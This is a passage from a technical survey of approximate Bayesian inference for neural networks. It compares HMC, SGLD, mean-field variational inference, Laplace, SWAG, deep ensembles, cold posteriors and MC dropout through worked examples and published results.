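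1. Draw a new momentum vector $r$ from a standard Gaussian. This is the push.
2. Simulate the motion with a fixed number of small "leapfrog" steps of size $\varepsilon$. Each one makes half a momentum update, moves the weights, and makes the other half:

$$r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \varepsilon r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w)$$

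3. Compute the total energy $H = U + K$ at the start and the end, and accept the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$.
4. After a rejection, keep the old weights and count them again as a sample.

If HMC simulated the motion exactly, it would conserve the total energy and accept every proposal. Finite steps introduce an error, and the accept-or-reject rule corrects for it. For example, a single weight with a standard Gaussian posterior might start at $w = 0$ with momentum 1. One leapfrog step of size 0.3 raises the energy from 0.500 to 0.501, so the acceptance probability is 0.999. A step of size 1.2 raises the energy to 0.759, and the acceptance probability falls to 0.77.

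Neal proves that an iteration leaves the target distribution unchanged, so if the weights follow the posterior beforehand, they still do afterwards. The proof relies on the leapfrog steps being reversible and preserving volume. The unknown constant $p(\mathcal{D})$ adds the same amount to both energies and cancels, so HMC never needs it. The fresh momentum is also essential because without it the total energy would stay almost constant, and the puck could never climb higher than its starting energy allows.

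A chain starts from an arbitrary point, so users discard its early samples, known as burn-in. They also run several chains from different starting points, because a chain stuck in one region can look stable until they compare it with another.

HMC assumes only that the posterior density is positive and has a gradient. It has trouble moving between probable regions separated by regions of very low probability, because its random momentum is rarely large enough to carry it across. Its computing time goes into the leapfrog steps, each of which requires a gradient over the whole training set.

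### The reference run on CIFAR-10

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on a modified ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers. They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one training image depend on the others in its batch and so makes the likelihood harder to interpret. They also replaced the ReLU units with smooth ones, which raised the acceptance rate. They used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images because this number divides evenly among 512 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. The prior on each weight was a Gaussian with variance 1/5.

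Izmailov and colleagues chose the length of each simulated path from a case with an exact answer. If the posterior were a round Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, the motion would be a rotation, and a path of length $\pi s/2$ would make a quarter turn. This would swap position and momentum, and because the momentum was drawn at random, the new position would be an independent sample. They used the prior's standard deviation for $s$ because they expected the prior to set the scale of most weights, and they later found this to be true in their samples.

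With $s = 0.447$ the path length is 0.702, so one sample takes 70,248 leapfrog steps at a step size of 0.00001. Larger steps would have needed less computation, but in a trial, making them ten times larger lowered the average acceptance probability from 72% to 22%.

Each of the three chains ran for 290 iterations, discarding 50 samples and keeping 240, for a total of 720 kept samples. Each iteration took 70,248 steps, so the three chains together made about 61 million passes over the training set, compared with 500 for an ordinary network in the same study. At roughly an hour per sample, a chain takes about twelve days.

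### Whether the chains covered the posterior

The main check was a statistic called $\hat{R}$, which compares the variance of a quantity pooled over all chains with its average variance within a chain. A value near 1 means the chains overlap. If two long chains both have variance 1 but their means are 0 and 2, the study's version of $\hat{R}$ is about 4.

Izmailov and colleagues computed $\hat{R}$ for every class probability on the CIFAR-10 test set, and about 91% of the values were below 1.1. The figure was 98% for a second network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Convergence was worse for the weights. Most had a low $\hat{R}$, but some had very large values, so the chains were sampling different distributions over the weights.

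Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because two chains can be far apart in weight space and still make the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weight vector but not the function. Other checks also looked fairly good. On CIFAR-10, performance rose slowly with burn-in length and levelled off at about 50 iterations. Dividing a fixed amount of computation among two or three chains was only slightly better than running one.

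In *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that the sampler did not cover the posterior. The posterior is a distribution over weights, so agreement between predictions does not show that the chains spent the right share of their time in each region of weight space. Bushnaq suspects that they jumped rapidly between valleys and spent too long in small ones rather than in large ones, which contain simpler functions that should generalise better.

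Bushnaq is right that $\hat{R}$ stays near 1 if all three chains overrepresent the same regions. The proposed mechanism is less convincing, because under HMC's acceptance rule a chain that moved freely between valleys would eventually visit each in proportion to its probability. The problem seems more likely to be that the chains cross between valleys too rarely, which fits their unequal accuracy on corrupted images. Bushnaq also starts from the claim that the HMC ensemble generalised worse than ordinary training, but this was true only on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues accept that no diagnostic can rule out the possibility that every chain has missed a large region.

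### Samplers that use small batches

Stochastic-gradient samplers estimate the gradient from a small random batch, as ordinary training does. The simplest is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to every training step. For a batch of $b$ examples out of $N$, *Can Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Provide Differential Privacy for Deep Learning?* (2021) gives the update as

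$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\nabla \log p(w) + \frac{N}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\Big) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The gradient pulls the weights towards high posterior density, and the noise $\xi$ stops them from settling there. Choosing batches at random adds more noise, which SGLD has to keep small. Making the step size $\eta$ a hundred times smaller shrinks the noise from $\xi$ in each step tenfold but the batch noise a hundredfold, so the noise from $\xi$ dominates when the steps are tiny. The rejection rate also goes to zero as the steps shrink, and *Bayesian autoencoders for data-driven discovery of coordinates, governing equations and fundamental constants* (2022) gives this as its reason for leaving out the accept-or-reject rule.

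Both arguments hold only in the limit. *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the samples remain biased, however long the sampler runs, if the step size stays above a fixed value. The sampler barely moves when the steps shrink towards zero. Izmailov and colleagues used a constant step size for their SGLD runs, and they expect the resulting errors to make the sampled distribution too wide.

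Stochastic-gradient HMC adds momentum and a friction term that counteracts the batch noise. Cyclical samplers repeatedly shrink the step size and then reset it to a large value. The large steps can move the weights to another low-loss region, and the sampler records its samples when the steps are small.

### Gaussian variational inference

VI turns sampling into an optimisation problem. Its most common form for neural networks gives each weight its own Gaussian:

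$$q(w) = \prod_j \mathcal{N}(w_j;\, \mu_j, \sigma_j^2)$$

This is called the mean-field approximation, because it treats the weights as independent. Training adjusts every $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ to maximise $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)] - \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p(w))$. The same objective underlies dropout, but with a different $q$. To get gradients, training writes each random weight as $w_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\epsilon_j$, where $\epsilon_j$ is standard Gaussian noise, so that the randomness doesn't depend on $\mu_j$ or $\sigma_j$. Unlike dropout's distribution, this $q$ has a density everywhere, so the KL divergence is finite.

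Independence is a strong assumption, because weights in a network compensate for one another. Dropping it is rarely possible, since a full covariance matrix for a million weights has about 500 billion distinct entries. In Ober's example of a linear model with 12 weights, a Gaussian with full covariance recovered the exact posterior and the true standard deviation of the prior, 0.155. The mean-field version, which assumes independence, did not recover the posterior and estimated the prior's standard deviation as 0.092.

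Researchers usually describe mean-field VI as overconfident. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, show that this is only half right. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, both weights have a prior variance of 1, and every training input has $x_1 = x_2$. The data then pin down the sum of the weights but reveal nothing about their difference. Let the inverse of the posterior covariance matrix have 51 on its diagonal and 50 elsewhere. The best mean-field Gaussian uses only the diagonal and gives each weight a variance of 1/51. The variances of the prediction, without observation noise, are:

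| Input | Prior | Exact posterior | Mean-field VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), like the training data | 2 | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| (1, −1), unlike the training data | 2 | 2 | 0.039 |

The mean-field variance is about twice the exact value on the familiar input and about one-fiftieth of it on the unfamiliar one. For linear regression with this kind of prior, Odgers and colleagues prove that the mean-field variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never below the exact value. In an extreme case with 1,024 weights and all the data along one line, the fitted model was almost as uncertain as the prior.

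The proof doesn't cover neural networks. The paper's evidence for them is a single comparison, in which a network with 512 units per layer had much wider error bars around the training data than one with 16. Drawing more samples from $q$ does not reach the posterior's other peaks, whatever the network's size.

### The Laplace approximation and SWAG

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained. At the trained weights $w^*$ the loss surface is level, so close by it looks like a parabola:

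$$U(w) \approx U(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^\top H\,(w - w^*)$$

The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives, or curvature, of $U$. Since the posterior is proportional to $e^{-U(w)}$, a parabolic $U$ gives a Gaussian posterior with mean $w^*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. With one weight, a curvature of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.5, and a curvature of 100 gives 0.1.

For a whole network, $H$ is as large as the full covariance matrix, so users approximate it. They may keep only its diagonal, or write each layer's block as a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices. Many treat only the last layer as uncertain. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, that layer has 650 weights and biases, so their full covariance matrix has 422,500 entries, which an ordinary computer can handle.

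Sampling from this Gaussian can produce poor networks, because the real loss may rise much faster than the parabola away from $w^*$. The linearised version therefore also approximates the network's output as a linear function of the weights, $f_w(x) \approx f_{w^*}(x) + J(x)(w - w^*)$, where $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the output. The output variance is then $J(x)H^{-1}J(x)^\top$, which can be computed without sampling.

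The Laplace approximation sets the width of its Gaussian using only the curvature of the log posterior at its peak. For a posterior proportional to $e^{-w^4}$, that curvature is zero, so the Gaussian is infinitely wide although the true standard deviation is 0.58. In a network, the prior adds some curvature in every direction, which keeps the width finite, but it can still be badly wrong. The last-layer version also treats the features from the earlier layers as certain, so if those layers map an unfamiliar image to ordinary features, the variance will be about the same as for a familiar image.

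SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to weights recorded late in training. Once the network has nearly converged, the user continues training at a fairly high learning rate and records the weights at intervals. The average of these records is the centre of the Gaussian. Its covariance combines the variance of each weight with the last 20 or so deviations from the average, which capture some of the correlations between weights. SWAG assumes that the spread of the recorded weights matches the shape of the posterior. However, a higher learning rate increases this spread, and the posterior does not depend on the learning rate.

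### Deep ensembles and the word "Bayesian"

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained with the usual algorithm from different random starts. With weight decay, each network ends up near a peak of the posterior. The ensemble can therefore cover several peaks, which a single Gaussian can't, but it doesn't capture the width of each peak.

| Method | What the user stores | Assumed shape of the posterior |
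|---|---|---|
| HMC | One network per sample (720 in the CIFAR-10 run) | None |
| Stochastic-gradient samplers | One network per sample | None |
| Mean-field VI | Two numbers per weight | One peak, independent Gaussian weights |
| Laplace, whole network | The trained network and its approximate curvature | One Gaussian peak |
| Laplace, last layer | The trained network and one small matrix | Gaussian last layer, all other weights certain |
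| SWAG | About 22 numbers per weight | One Gaussian peak with some correlations |
| Deep ensemble | One network per member | Several peaks without width |

Researchers first presented ensembles as a non-Bayesian rival to VI. Wilson and Izmailov (2021) dispute this in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, treating the predictive distribution as an integral to compute from perhaps 10 to 100 points. With so few points, each should lie in a region of high probability, and together they should represent different functions. Ensemble members meet both requirements, while repeated samples from one Gaussian give nearly the same function. In a small regression problem, adding ensemble members brought the result much closer to an HMC reference, but adding VI samples barely helped.

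One objection to calling an ensemble Bayesian is that it does not converge to the posterior as members are added. Wilson and Izmailov reply that variational inference and the Laplace approximation don't converge to it either, yet are still called Bayesian. Another objection is that an ensemble weights every member equally, although posterior probability may differ between peaks. They answer that the members have similar losses and that the loss surface has a similar shape around each one. This assumption about the network is plausible, but nothing in the method enforces it.

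They concede that an ensemble is often a silly approximation when the posterior has a single peak. In the two-weight example above, every member trained with weight decay would reach the same solution, so the ensemble's variance on the input (1, −1) would be zero, although the exact variance is 2. Ensembles work for neural networks because different training runs end at different solutions. MultiSWAG fits a SWAG Gaussian around each member, which restores some of the spread around each solution that a plain ensemble leaves out.

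Whether an ensemble is called Bayesian matters mainly for interpreting comparisons between methods. If an ensemble outperforms variational inference and is also closer to the true posterior predictive distribution, its success doesn't count against averaging over the posterior. But an ensemble can resemble Hamiltonian Monte Carlo more closely than variational inference does and still approximate the posterior poorly. The spread among its members comes from random initialization, and no rule ties that spread to the data.

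### Cold posteriors

All of these methods aim at the posterior that Bayes' rule defines. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that a different target predicted better. They raised the posterior to a power,

$$p_T(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \big(p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T},$$

where $T$ is now a temperature. Bayes' rule corresponds to $T = 1$, and a lower temperature gives a sharper, "cold" posterior. At $T = 0.1$, a weight setting that was twice as probable as another becomes 1,024 times as probable. This amounts to counting every training example ten times and making a Gaussian prior's variance ten times smaller.

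Wenzel and colleagues sampled the weights of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a stochastic-gradient method. The network predicted much better at temperatures below 0.1, down to 0.0001, than at $T = 1$, where it did worse than a single ordinary network. A text classifier on the IMDB reviews did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. The researchers also found that earlier papers with good results had often used cold posteriors (temperatures below 1), in at least two cases by accident. They asked why anyone should work on better approximations to a posterior that predicts poorly.

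They first suspected the sampler. But the weights and momenta passed statistical tests of the simulation's accuracy, and on artificial data drawn from the model itself, small networks did best at $T = 1$ with both the sampler and HMC. That left the prior and the likelihood as possible causes.

Izmailov and colleagues blamed data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each image. They reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues with and without it and obtained these accuracies:

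| Normalisation | Augmentation | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling the posterior improved results when the training images were augmented and worsened them when they were not. It may help with augmentation because the altered copies carry extra information but the likelihood still counts each image once, which makes the posterior at $T = 1$ too wide. Their HMC sampler also gave its best accuracy and likelihood on IMDB at $T = 1$.

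Augmentation does not fully explain why cooling helps. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, built models with a valid likelihood for augmented images, and cooling still helped. Others have pointed to how people assemble datasets. If a dataset keeps an image only when three people independently give it the same label, the likelihood should contain the cube of that label's probability, because the label represents three independent judgements.

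*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the models in all these cases underfit. A wrong prior or likelihood can make a Bayesian model fit the data too closely or too loosely, and cooling helps only when the fit is too loose. This describes when the effect appears, but not why a given model underfits.

Work from 2026 adds the approximation as a cause. In the two-weight example, the prior and likelihood are both correct and the data are not augmented. Setting the temperature of mean-field VI to $T$ multiplies its variances by $T$, so $T \approx 0.5$ corrects the error on the familiar input, but correcting the error on the unfamiliar input would need $T \approx 50$. Odgers and colleagues found the same conflict on real regression datasets. A cold posterior best matched the exact predictions on familiar inputs, while unfamiliar inputs always needed a higher temperature,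 often above 1.

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven approximate methods on three image datasets without data augmentation. Cooling the posterior clearly helped mean-field VI and had mixed effects on the Laplace approximation. It had the least effect on ensembles trained to keep their members' weights apart, and slightly more on those trained to keep their members' predictions apart. The researchers had a small tuning budget and selected settings by accuracy, so the ranking of methods is less secure than the finding that the effect of cooling depends on the method.

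The effect has also appeared outside classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that colder posteriors did better in Bayesian Q-learning, where an agent learns the value of its actions by trial and error. Statisticians use a related technique, raising only the likelihood to a power, which *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) describes as a popular way to make inference robust when the model is wrong.

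As of late 2026, the evidence favours several causes of the effect over a single one. Experiments with the most accurate sampler and no augmentation show little sign of the effect, so it is weak evidence against Bayesian averaging itself. It does occur with methods that need less computation, and Cheng and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing the temperature on held-out data. However, the results for mean-field VI suggest that a temperature that suits familiar held-out data can make the model more overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

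### What the prior and the likelihood settle in advance

Even a perfect sampler returns only the posterior of the model it was given. Suppose someone estimates a constant from 100 measurements with a nearly flat prior. If the model assumes a noise standard deviation of 1, the posterior standard deviation is 0.1. If the true noise standard deviation is 0.25, the posterior standard deviation should be 0.025, and running the sampler for longer won't correct this. Raising the likelihood to the power 16 will, because it is the same as assuming the correct noise. Some cold posteriors may work this way, by correcting a mistake in the likelihood.

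A wrong prior can make the variance on unfamiliar inputs wrong even when the posterior is computed exactly. In the two-weight example, the exact variance of 2 on the unfamiliar input comes entirely from the prior. With a prior variance of 4 for each weight, it would be 8, while the variance on the familiar input would stay at 0.020. The training data cannot show which prior is right because they contain no information about the difference between the weights.

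This may explain why the prior hardly matters in experiments on familiar data. Cheng and colleagues tried four families of prior, some with much heavier tails than a Gaussian, and got nearly the same accuracy curves. On IMDB, Izmailov and colleagues obtained accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% with three priors, and a wide range of prior variances worked well on both IMDB and CIFAR-10. These tests mostly measure predictions that the data already determine, so they are much weaker evidence about how the prior affects predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

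Izmailov and colleagues conclude instead that the architecture matters more than the prior distribution over weights. A prior over weights affects predictions only through the functions the network computes, and the same Gaussian gives very different functions in a convolutional network and a fully connected one. They are probably right, but this makes a good prior harder to choose. People can judge whether a function looks reasonable, but few could say how a variance of 1/5 on every weight affects predictions for a photograph unlike any in the training set.

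## How dropout's uncertainty differs from the posterior's

A regression with one weight is a convenient check on MC dropout because its exact posterior is easy to compute. Suppose that $y = wx$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, the true weight is 2, every input is $+1$ or $-1$, and the prior on the weight is a standard Gaussian. Suppose also that $xy$ averages exactly 2 in the data, so that sampling noise doesn't affect the comparison. After $N$ points, the posterior has mean $2N/(N+1)$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{N+1}$.

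Dropout keeps the weight with probability 0.9 and otherwise replaces it with zero. If the learned value is $m$, the passes have mean $0.9m$ and variance $0.09m^2$. With negligible weight decay, training minimises the expected squared error, which apart from the noise is

$$(2 - 0.9m)^2 + 0.09m^2$$

The minimum is at $m = 2$ whatever the number of data points, because $N$ does not appear in the formula.

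| Data points | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Dropout mean | Dropout standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.30 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

After 10,000 points the posterior is concentrated almost entirely at 2, but one dropout pass in ten still uses a weight of zero. Dropout's mean is also 10% too low. A learned value of 2.22 would raise the mean to 2, but it would also raise the error from 0.40 to 0.44, because the masks add more noise when the weight is larger.

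Adding the weight decay that corresponds to the prior does not make dropout's uncertainty shrink with more data. The learned value becomes $2N/(N+1)$, so dropout's standard deviation rises from 0.55 with ten data points to 0.59 with a hundred, while the posterior's falls.

### Risk and uncertainty

Ian Osband argued in a 2016 workshop paper that dropout at a fixed rate measures risk rather than uncertainty. Risk here is roughly aleatoric uncertainty, and uncertainty is roughly epistemic uncertainty.

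Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, restate Osband's argument and correct the formula for the best weights. Their network adds up $K$ weights, each with its own mask, to predict a target with average $\bar{y}$. After training, its output has

$$\text{mean} = \frac{Kp\,\bar{y}}{Kp - p + 1}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{Kp(1-p)\,\bar{y}^2}{(Kp - p + 1)^2}$$

With $K = 1$, $p = 0.9$ and $\bar{y} = 2$, these give the mean of 1.8 and variance of 0.36 in the one-weight example. With 100 weights and the same data, the bias almost disappears and the standard deviation drops from 0.6 to 0.067. This matches the posterior's standard deviation only if there are about 225 data points.

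The formula contains neither the number of data points nor their noise. Verdoja and Kyrki tested this by training networks of 500 weights on 3,200 numbers scattered around 10, with a noise standard deviation of 1 in one dataset and 10 in the other. With a nearly flat prior on the mean, the exact posterior variance would be 0.0003 for the less noisy data and 0.031 for the noisier data. The networks' variances were 0.058 and 0.076 at a dropout rate of 0.2, and 0.214 and 0.249 at a rate of 0.5. Verdoja and Kyrki attributed the small effect of the noise to sampling error, but that error should be very small over the million passes they used, so slightly unequal weights are a more likely cause.

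The spread therefore mostly measures the noise that dropout itself adds. Osband is right that it is not uncertainty, since more data do not reduce it, but wrong to call it risk, since it barely changed when the noise variance rose a hundredfold.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of the objection for any architecture and any loss. Training minimises the average loss over the examples plus a penalty. Repeating every example a thousand times doesn't change that average, so it doesn't change the fitted dropout distribution either. The proof assumes fixed weight decay, whereas the variational derivation requires weight decay to shrink as $N$ grows. This scaling makes little difference in the one-weight example, where duplicating 100 points should cut the standard deviation from 0.100 to 0.071. With the proper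 weight decay, dropout's standard deviation goes from 0.594 to 0.597.

This matters most when a system uses its uncertainty to decide what to try next. Suppose an agent chooses between an action with an average reward of 2 and another whose reward is always 1. Each time, it draws a value for the uncertain action from its distribution and takes the action with the higher value. With the exact posterior, it soon picks the better action almost every time. With dropout, the drawn value is zero in 10% of passes, so the agent keeps making the wrong choice that often however long it runs.

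Dropout can also understate uncertainty. If an action has earned no reward so far, its learned weight and the spread are both zero, so the agent has no reason to try it again. Osband and colleagues report that dropout did poorly on a family of exploration tasks in which only one policy earns the reward and every step towards it carries a small penalty.

### A dropout rate that falls with the data

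The usual reply is that the dropout rate doesn't have to be fixed. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, treats the keep probability as a learnable parameter and solves the linear case exactly. As the amount of data grows without limit, the optimal dropout rate goes to zero and the approximate posterior shrinks to a single point, as the true posterior does. Concrete Dropout later made it practical to learn the rate in deep networks.

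Reaching the right limit does not guarantee the right width on the way there. In the one-weight example, the chapter's objective is smallest when

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{2N^2}{N+1}$$

The dropout rate therefore falls exponentially with the number of data points, while the posterior's standard deviation falls only as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

| Data points | Learned dropout rate | Dropout standard deviation | Posterior standard deviation |
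|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.30 |

With ten data points, learning the dropout rate makes the spread about 1,500 times too small, so dropout is overconfident here, whereas it was underconfident with a fixed rate.

In wide networks, dropout seems to overstate uncertainty instead. *Deep Insights* fits a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units to data from a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1. The epistemic standard deviation falls as the dataset grows from 10 to 10,000 points, but it stays above 0.5. A least-squares line through 10,000 such points has a standard error of about 0.01 in the middle of the data. The network should be less certain because it can represent many more functions than a line, but a standard deviation fifty times larger is probably too much.

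This is at least partly because the entropy term in the objective pushes the dropout rate up in large layers. The learned rates at 10,000 points were still between 0.1 and 0.2 in the thesis, and Gal and colleagues later found even higher ones on the same task. They also report that the uncertainty of an agent using Concrete Dropout fell as it gathered experience, which is the right direction. Osband and colleagues agree that learning the rate improves the approximation, but point out that the method guarantees nothing about how fast the spread converges or how far it is from exact inference.

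The variational objective can also be best at the wrong dropout rate. Gal trained networks with several rates and compared the objective with the likelihood on held-out data. For two of the three assumed noise levels, the two measures rose and fell together. For the third, the objective was better at a rate of 0.5 than without dropout, but the held-out likelihood was worse. With a thousand times as many data points, the two measures agreed again, which suggests that the prior had outweighed the data.

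Random perturbations can give exactly the right spread if they enter in a different place. Osband and colleagues add fresh noise to the labels, draw a weight $\tilde{w}$ from the prior, and penalise the distance from $\tilde{w}$ instead of the distance from zero. In the one-weight example, with noisy labels $\tilde{y}_i$, each fit gives

$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i \tilde{y}_i + \tilde{w}}{N+1}$$

The numerator has variance $N + 1$, so the fits have variance $1/(N+1)$, the same as the posterior. The match is exact for every linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. In these fits, the noise shrinks relative to the data as the data accumulate, whereas a dropout mask removes the same share of the weights no matter how many examples were used to train them.

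### Error bars that follow the output

The variance formula also contains $\bar{y}^2$, so dropout's standard deviation grows in proportion to the network's prediction. In the one-weight example, a true weight of 20 would give dropout a standard deviation of 6 but leave the posterior's unchanged. The width of the error bars can therefore depend on the choice of units. A network with no constant offset in its last layer would give error bars about fifteen times wider for a room at 293 kelvin than for the same room at 20 degrees Celsius, although a degree is the same size on both scales.

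Verdoja and Kyrki found the same behaviour in a small network with several nonlinear layers. They trained it on noisy data with a constant average of 0.5. When the last layer had an offset, training set all the weights to zero and stored the 0.5 in the offset. Dropout can't remove the offset, so the spread vanished. Without the offset, the spread was constant at a given dropout rate and larger at higher rates. The data were the same in both cases, so the epistemic uncertainty should have been nearly the same.

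On noise-free curves, dropout's error bars were wide where the curve was far from zero and narrow where it was close to zero. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when a network's outputs vary widely, because nonlinear layers after the last dropout mask can weaken this effect.

In the best-known plots supporting MC dropout, whether the uncertainty keeps growing away from the data depends on the network's activation function. Gal and Ghahramani extrapolated the carbon dioxide record beyond its last reading, and the error bars of their ReLU network widened with distance, as one would hope. The error bars stayed bounded for a network with tanh units, which level off at $-1$ and $1$. They attribute this to the Gaussian processes that the two networks approximate, which differ in the same way.

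The widening of dropout's uncertainty away from the data has a simpler explanation that does not involve a posterior. The outputs of ReLU units keep growing as inputs move farther out, so switching the units on and off changes the prediction more. The outputs of tanh units level off, and so does the effect of the dropout masks. The widening therefore depends on how far out an input lies, not on where the training data are. Inputs beyond the edge of the data are usually both far out and away from the training points, but inputs in a gap in the middle are only away from the training points.

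### Gaps between clusters of data

If a dataset has two clusters with nothing between them, a good model should be confident in each cluster and less confident in the gap. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that some common approximations cannot do this in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, no matter how they are trained.

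For MC dropout, they assume a fully connected network and no masks on the inputs. The first layer is then fixed. If hidden unit $i$ receives the input $a_i(x)$ and has the random output weight $w_i$, the variance of the prediction is

$$\text{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \text{Var}[w_i]\,\text{ReLU}\big(a_i(x)\big)^2 + \text{Var}[b],$$

where $b$ is the output offset. Each $a_i$ is a straight-line function of the input, so its squared ReLU is flat on one side and a rising parabola on the other. Such a curve is convex, meaning that it never bulges above the straight line between two of its points. A sum of convex curves is convex too. Dropout's variance in the gap therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at the two ends.

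The limit for mean-field VI is weaker and applies only to certain line segments. On these segments, the variance at a point between the ends is at most the sum of the variances at the ends. The segment must either pass through the origin or cross one of the planes $x_d = 0$ at a right angle, and the point must be closer to the origin or the plane, respectively, than both ends are. If the standard deviation is 0.1 in each cluster, the limit in the gap between them is 0.14 under mean-field VI and 0.1 under dropout.

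The missing ingredient is correlation between weights. Three hidden units can form a tent-shaped function,

$$c\,\big[\text{ReLU}(x+1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x-1)\big],$$

which equals zero at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ and equals $c$ at $x = 0$. If the data lie at $-1$ and $1$, they say nothing about $c$, and the posterior can leave it uncertain. The three output weights must then vary together in the ratio $1 : -2 : 1$, so that their effects cancel at the data. Dropout and mean-field VI make the weights independent, and the variances of independent weights can only add up.

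Exact inference in linear regression also gives a convex variance, so a convex variance is not necessarily a mistake. Foong and colleagues therefore compared MC dropout and mean-field VI with two references on a small dataset with two clusters. The references were HMC on a network with 50 hidden units and exact inference in the Gaussian process that such a network approaches as its width grows. The two references gave almost indistinguishable results, and both were much less certain in the gap between the clusters than in the clusters themselves. MC dropout and mean-field VI were about as confident in the gap as in the clusters, so the approximation causes the failure rather than the model or its prior.

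Some approximations that need little compute do not fail this way. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that the linearised Laplace approximation did far better than mean-field VI between clusters of data. It also found that the standard train–test splits of a popular collection of regression datasets do not properly test predictions in gaps, so a method can score well on them and still fail there.

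### What depth changes

The theoretical limits disappear with two or more hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that a wide enough ReLU network with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean and variance arbitrarily closely over a bounded region, using either mean-field Gaussian weights or dropout with any dropout rate. In the mean-field construction, one unit in the second hidden layer computes the desired mean and passes it to the output through an almost fixed weight. Another computes the desired standard deviation and passes it on through a random weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

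The dropout result again requires that the inputs are not masked. If they are, no network of any depth can have a small variance at both of two points where its mean predictions differ widely. This may be one reason the learned dropout rate of the input layer always fell to practically zero when Gal and colleagues tried Concrete Dropout on standard regression datasets.

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, make a broader case for deep mean-field networks. They start with linear networks, whose layers multiply out to a single matrix. For example, if $b_1$ and $b_2$ are random weights in one layer and $a$ is a random weight in the next, all independent, the network computes $ab_1x_1 + ab_2x_2$. The two coefficients share the factor $a$, so they are correlated although the weights are not. They prove that three layers are enough to allow a correlation between any two entries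 of the combined matrix, and they partly extend the result to nonlinear networks. They also prove that mean-field weights in a wide enough network with two hidden layers can reproduce any posterior predictive distribution for regression.

These theorems guarantee that good settings exist, but not that training finds them. Foong and colleagues measured what training finds with an overconfidence ratio, the standard deviation of the reference Gaussian process divided by that of the approximation. A value of 10 means that the error bars are ten times too narrow. They computed the ratio at 300 points along a line through the two clusters, for networks of several depths with 50 units per layer. HMC, which they ran with one and two hidden layers, agreed closely with the Gaussian process. MC dropout and mean-field VI were often overconfident by a factor of about ten in the gap between the clusters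 and somewhat underconfident in the clusters, and extra layers did not help. When they started training from weights that already gave the right error bars, optimising the variational objective removed the extra uncertainty in the gap, so the objective is at least partly responsible for the overconfidence there.

They also tested the consequences for active learning, in which the model chooses its own training examples. The data came from ship engines, with 14 inputs per example. Each model started with five random examples and added 50 more, one at a time, each time choosing the one with the most uncertain prediction. The table gives the test error with chosen examples, then with random ones. A model that always predicts the average has an error near 1.

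| Hidden layers | Gaussian process | Mean-field VI | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.15 | 0.69 / 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 / 0.13 | 0.46 / 0.23 | 0.36 / 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 / 0.15 | 0.35 / 0.28 | 0.38 / 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 / 0.16 | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.45 / 0.47 |

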